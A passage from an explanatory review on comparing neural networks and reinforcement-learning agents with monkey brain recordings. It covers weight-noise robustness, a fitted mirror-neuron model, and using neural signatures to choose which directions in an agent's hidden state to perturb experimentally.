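Braun and colleagues then asked which pressures would remove this freedom. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs does, but robustness to noise in the weights does. A network with one hidden unit shows why. Let the first weight be $q$ and the second $1/q$, so that the output equals the input for every $q$. If both weights fluctuate independently with a small variance $\sigma^2$, an input of 1 produces an output with a variance of about

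$$\sigma^2\left(q^2 + \frac{1}{q^2}\right)$$

This is $2\sigma^2$ when $q = 1$ and about $100\sigma^2$ when $q = 10$, so noisy weights favour a balanced solution. In the general case, the most robust solutions all have the same pattern of similarities between stimuli, which the task determines. If brain connections are noisy, brains and robust networks may resemble each other for this reason.

The proof covers linear networks with two layers, although simulations of nonlinear networks agreed with it. The result means that a high similarity score isn't evidence about function without a further argument. It doesn't imply that an agent's hidden activity is arbitrary, because a nonlinear function removes some of the freedom by preventing units from mixing arbitrarily, as Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching units shows.

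Even matching every recorded neuron doesn't supply that argument. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) built a network with 355 units, one for each neuron recorded in three areas of the monkey brain that are active when the animal performs an action or watches one. They trained 20 versions to reproduce the neurons' firing, with an average correlation of 0.94, and then silenced different types of unit. Silencing inhibitory units most damaged the information about whether an action should take place.

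Nobody can yet silence these cell types selectively in monkeys, so the model is useful for predicting what would happen. But the researchers acknowledge that many connection patterns can produce the same firing. For example, an accumulator and its copy have identical traces, so a network fitted to those traces could have the connection running in either direction. Silencing the accumulator would stop both, while silencing the copy would stop only the copy. However well the model fits, its predictions still need confirmation from animal experiments.

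### What neural recordings add to direct analysis

Researchers who can intervene on an agent directly don't need neural recordings to establish its mechanism. Neuroscience is still a good place to start, because it supplies hypotheses, such as the running sum, and existing tasks and analyses for testing them. Researchers who started with only the network's weights would have to invent all of these.

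It makes sense to use the neural signature to choose which direction in an agent's hidden state to perturb. If a regression finds a direction along which activity ramps as it does in monkey LIP, the researcher can predict how a push along it will change the agent's answers and response times, and how long the effect will last, and then test those predictions. If they fail, the agent doesn't use the proposed mechanism, even if its ramps match the monkey's perfectly. If they succeed, they support the claim about the agent, and the monkey data add little to that support.

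Starting from the brain also has a drawback, because researchers tend to find only what they looked for. Mante and colleagues found their selection mechanism in the network and then proposed it as a hypothesis about the cortex. A search for units that resemble known neurons would probably have missed it, because the mechanism depends on how activity settles across the whole network.

The agents in these comparisons are mostly small, with 50 to 256 recurrent units in the random-dot, timing, patch-foraging and maze studies. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* uses larger agents, but it compares their behaviour with that of animals and does not use neural recordings. In a layer of 128 units, a researcher can perturb every unit and each of the 8,128 pairs. With 512 units there are 130,816 pairs, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Good hypotheses about which units to perturb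 should therefore become more valuable as agents grow, but animal studies can supply them only for tasks that animals can do.
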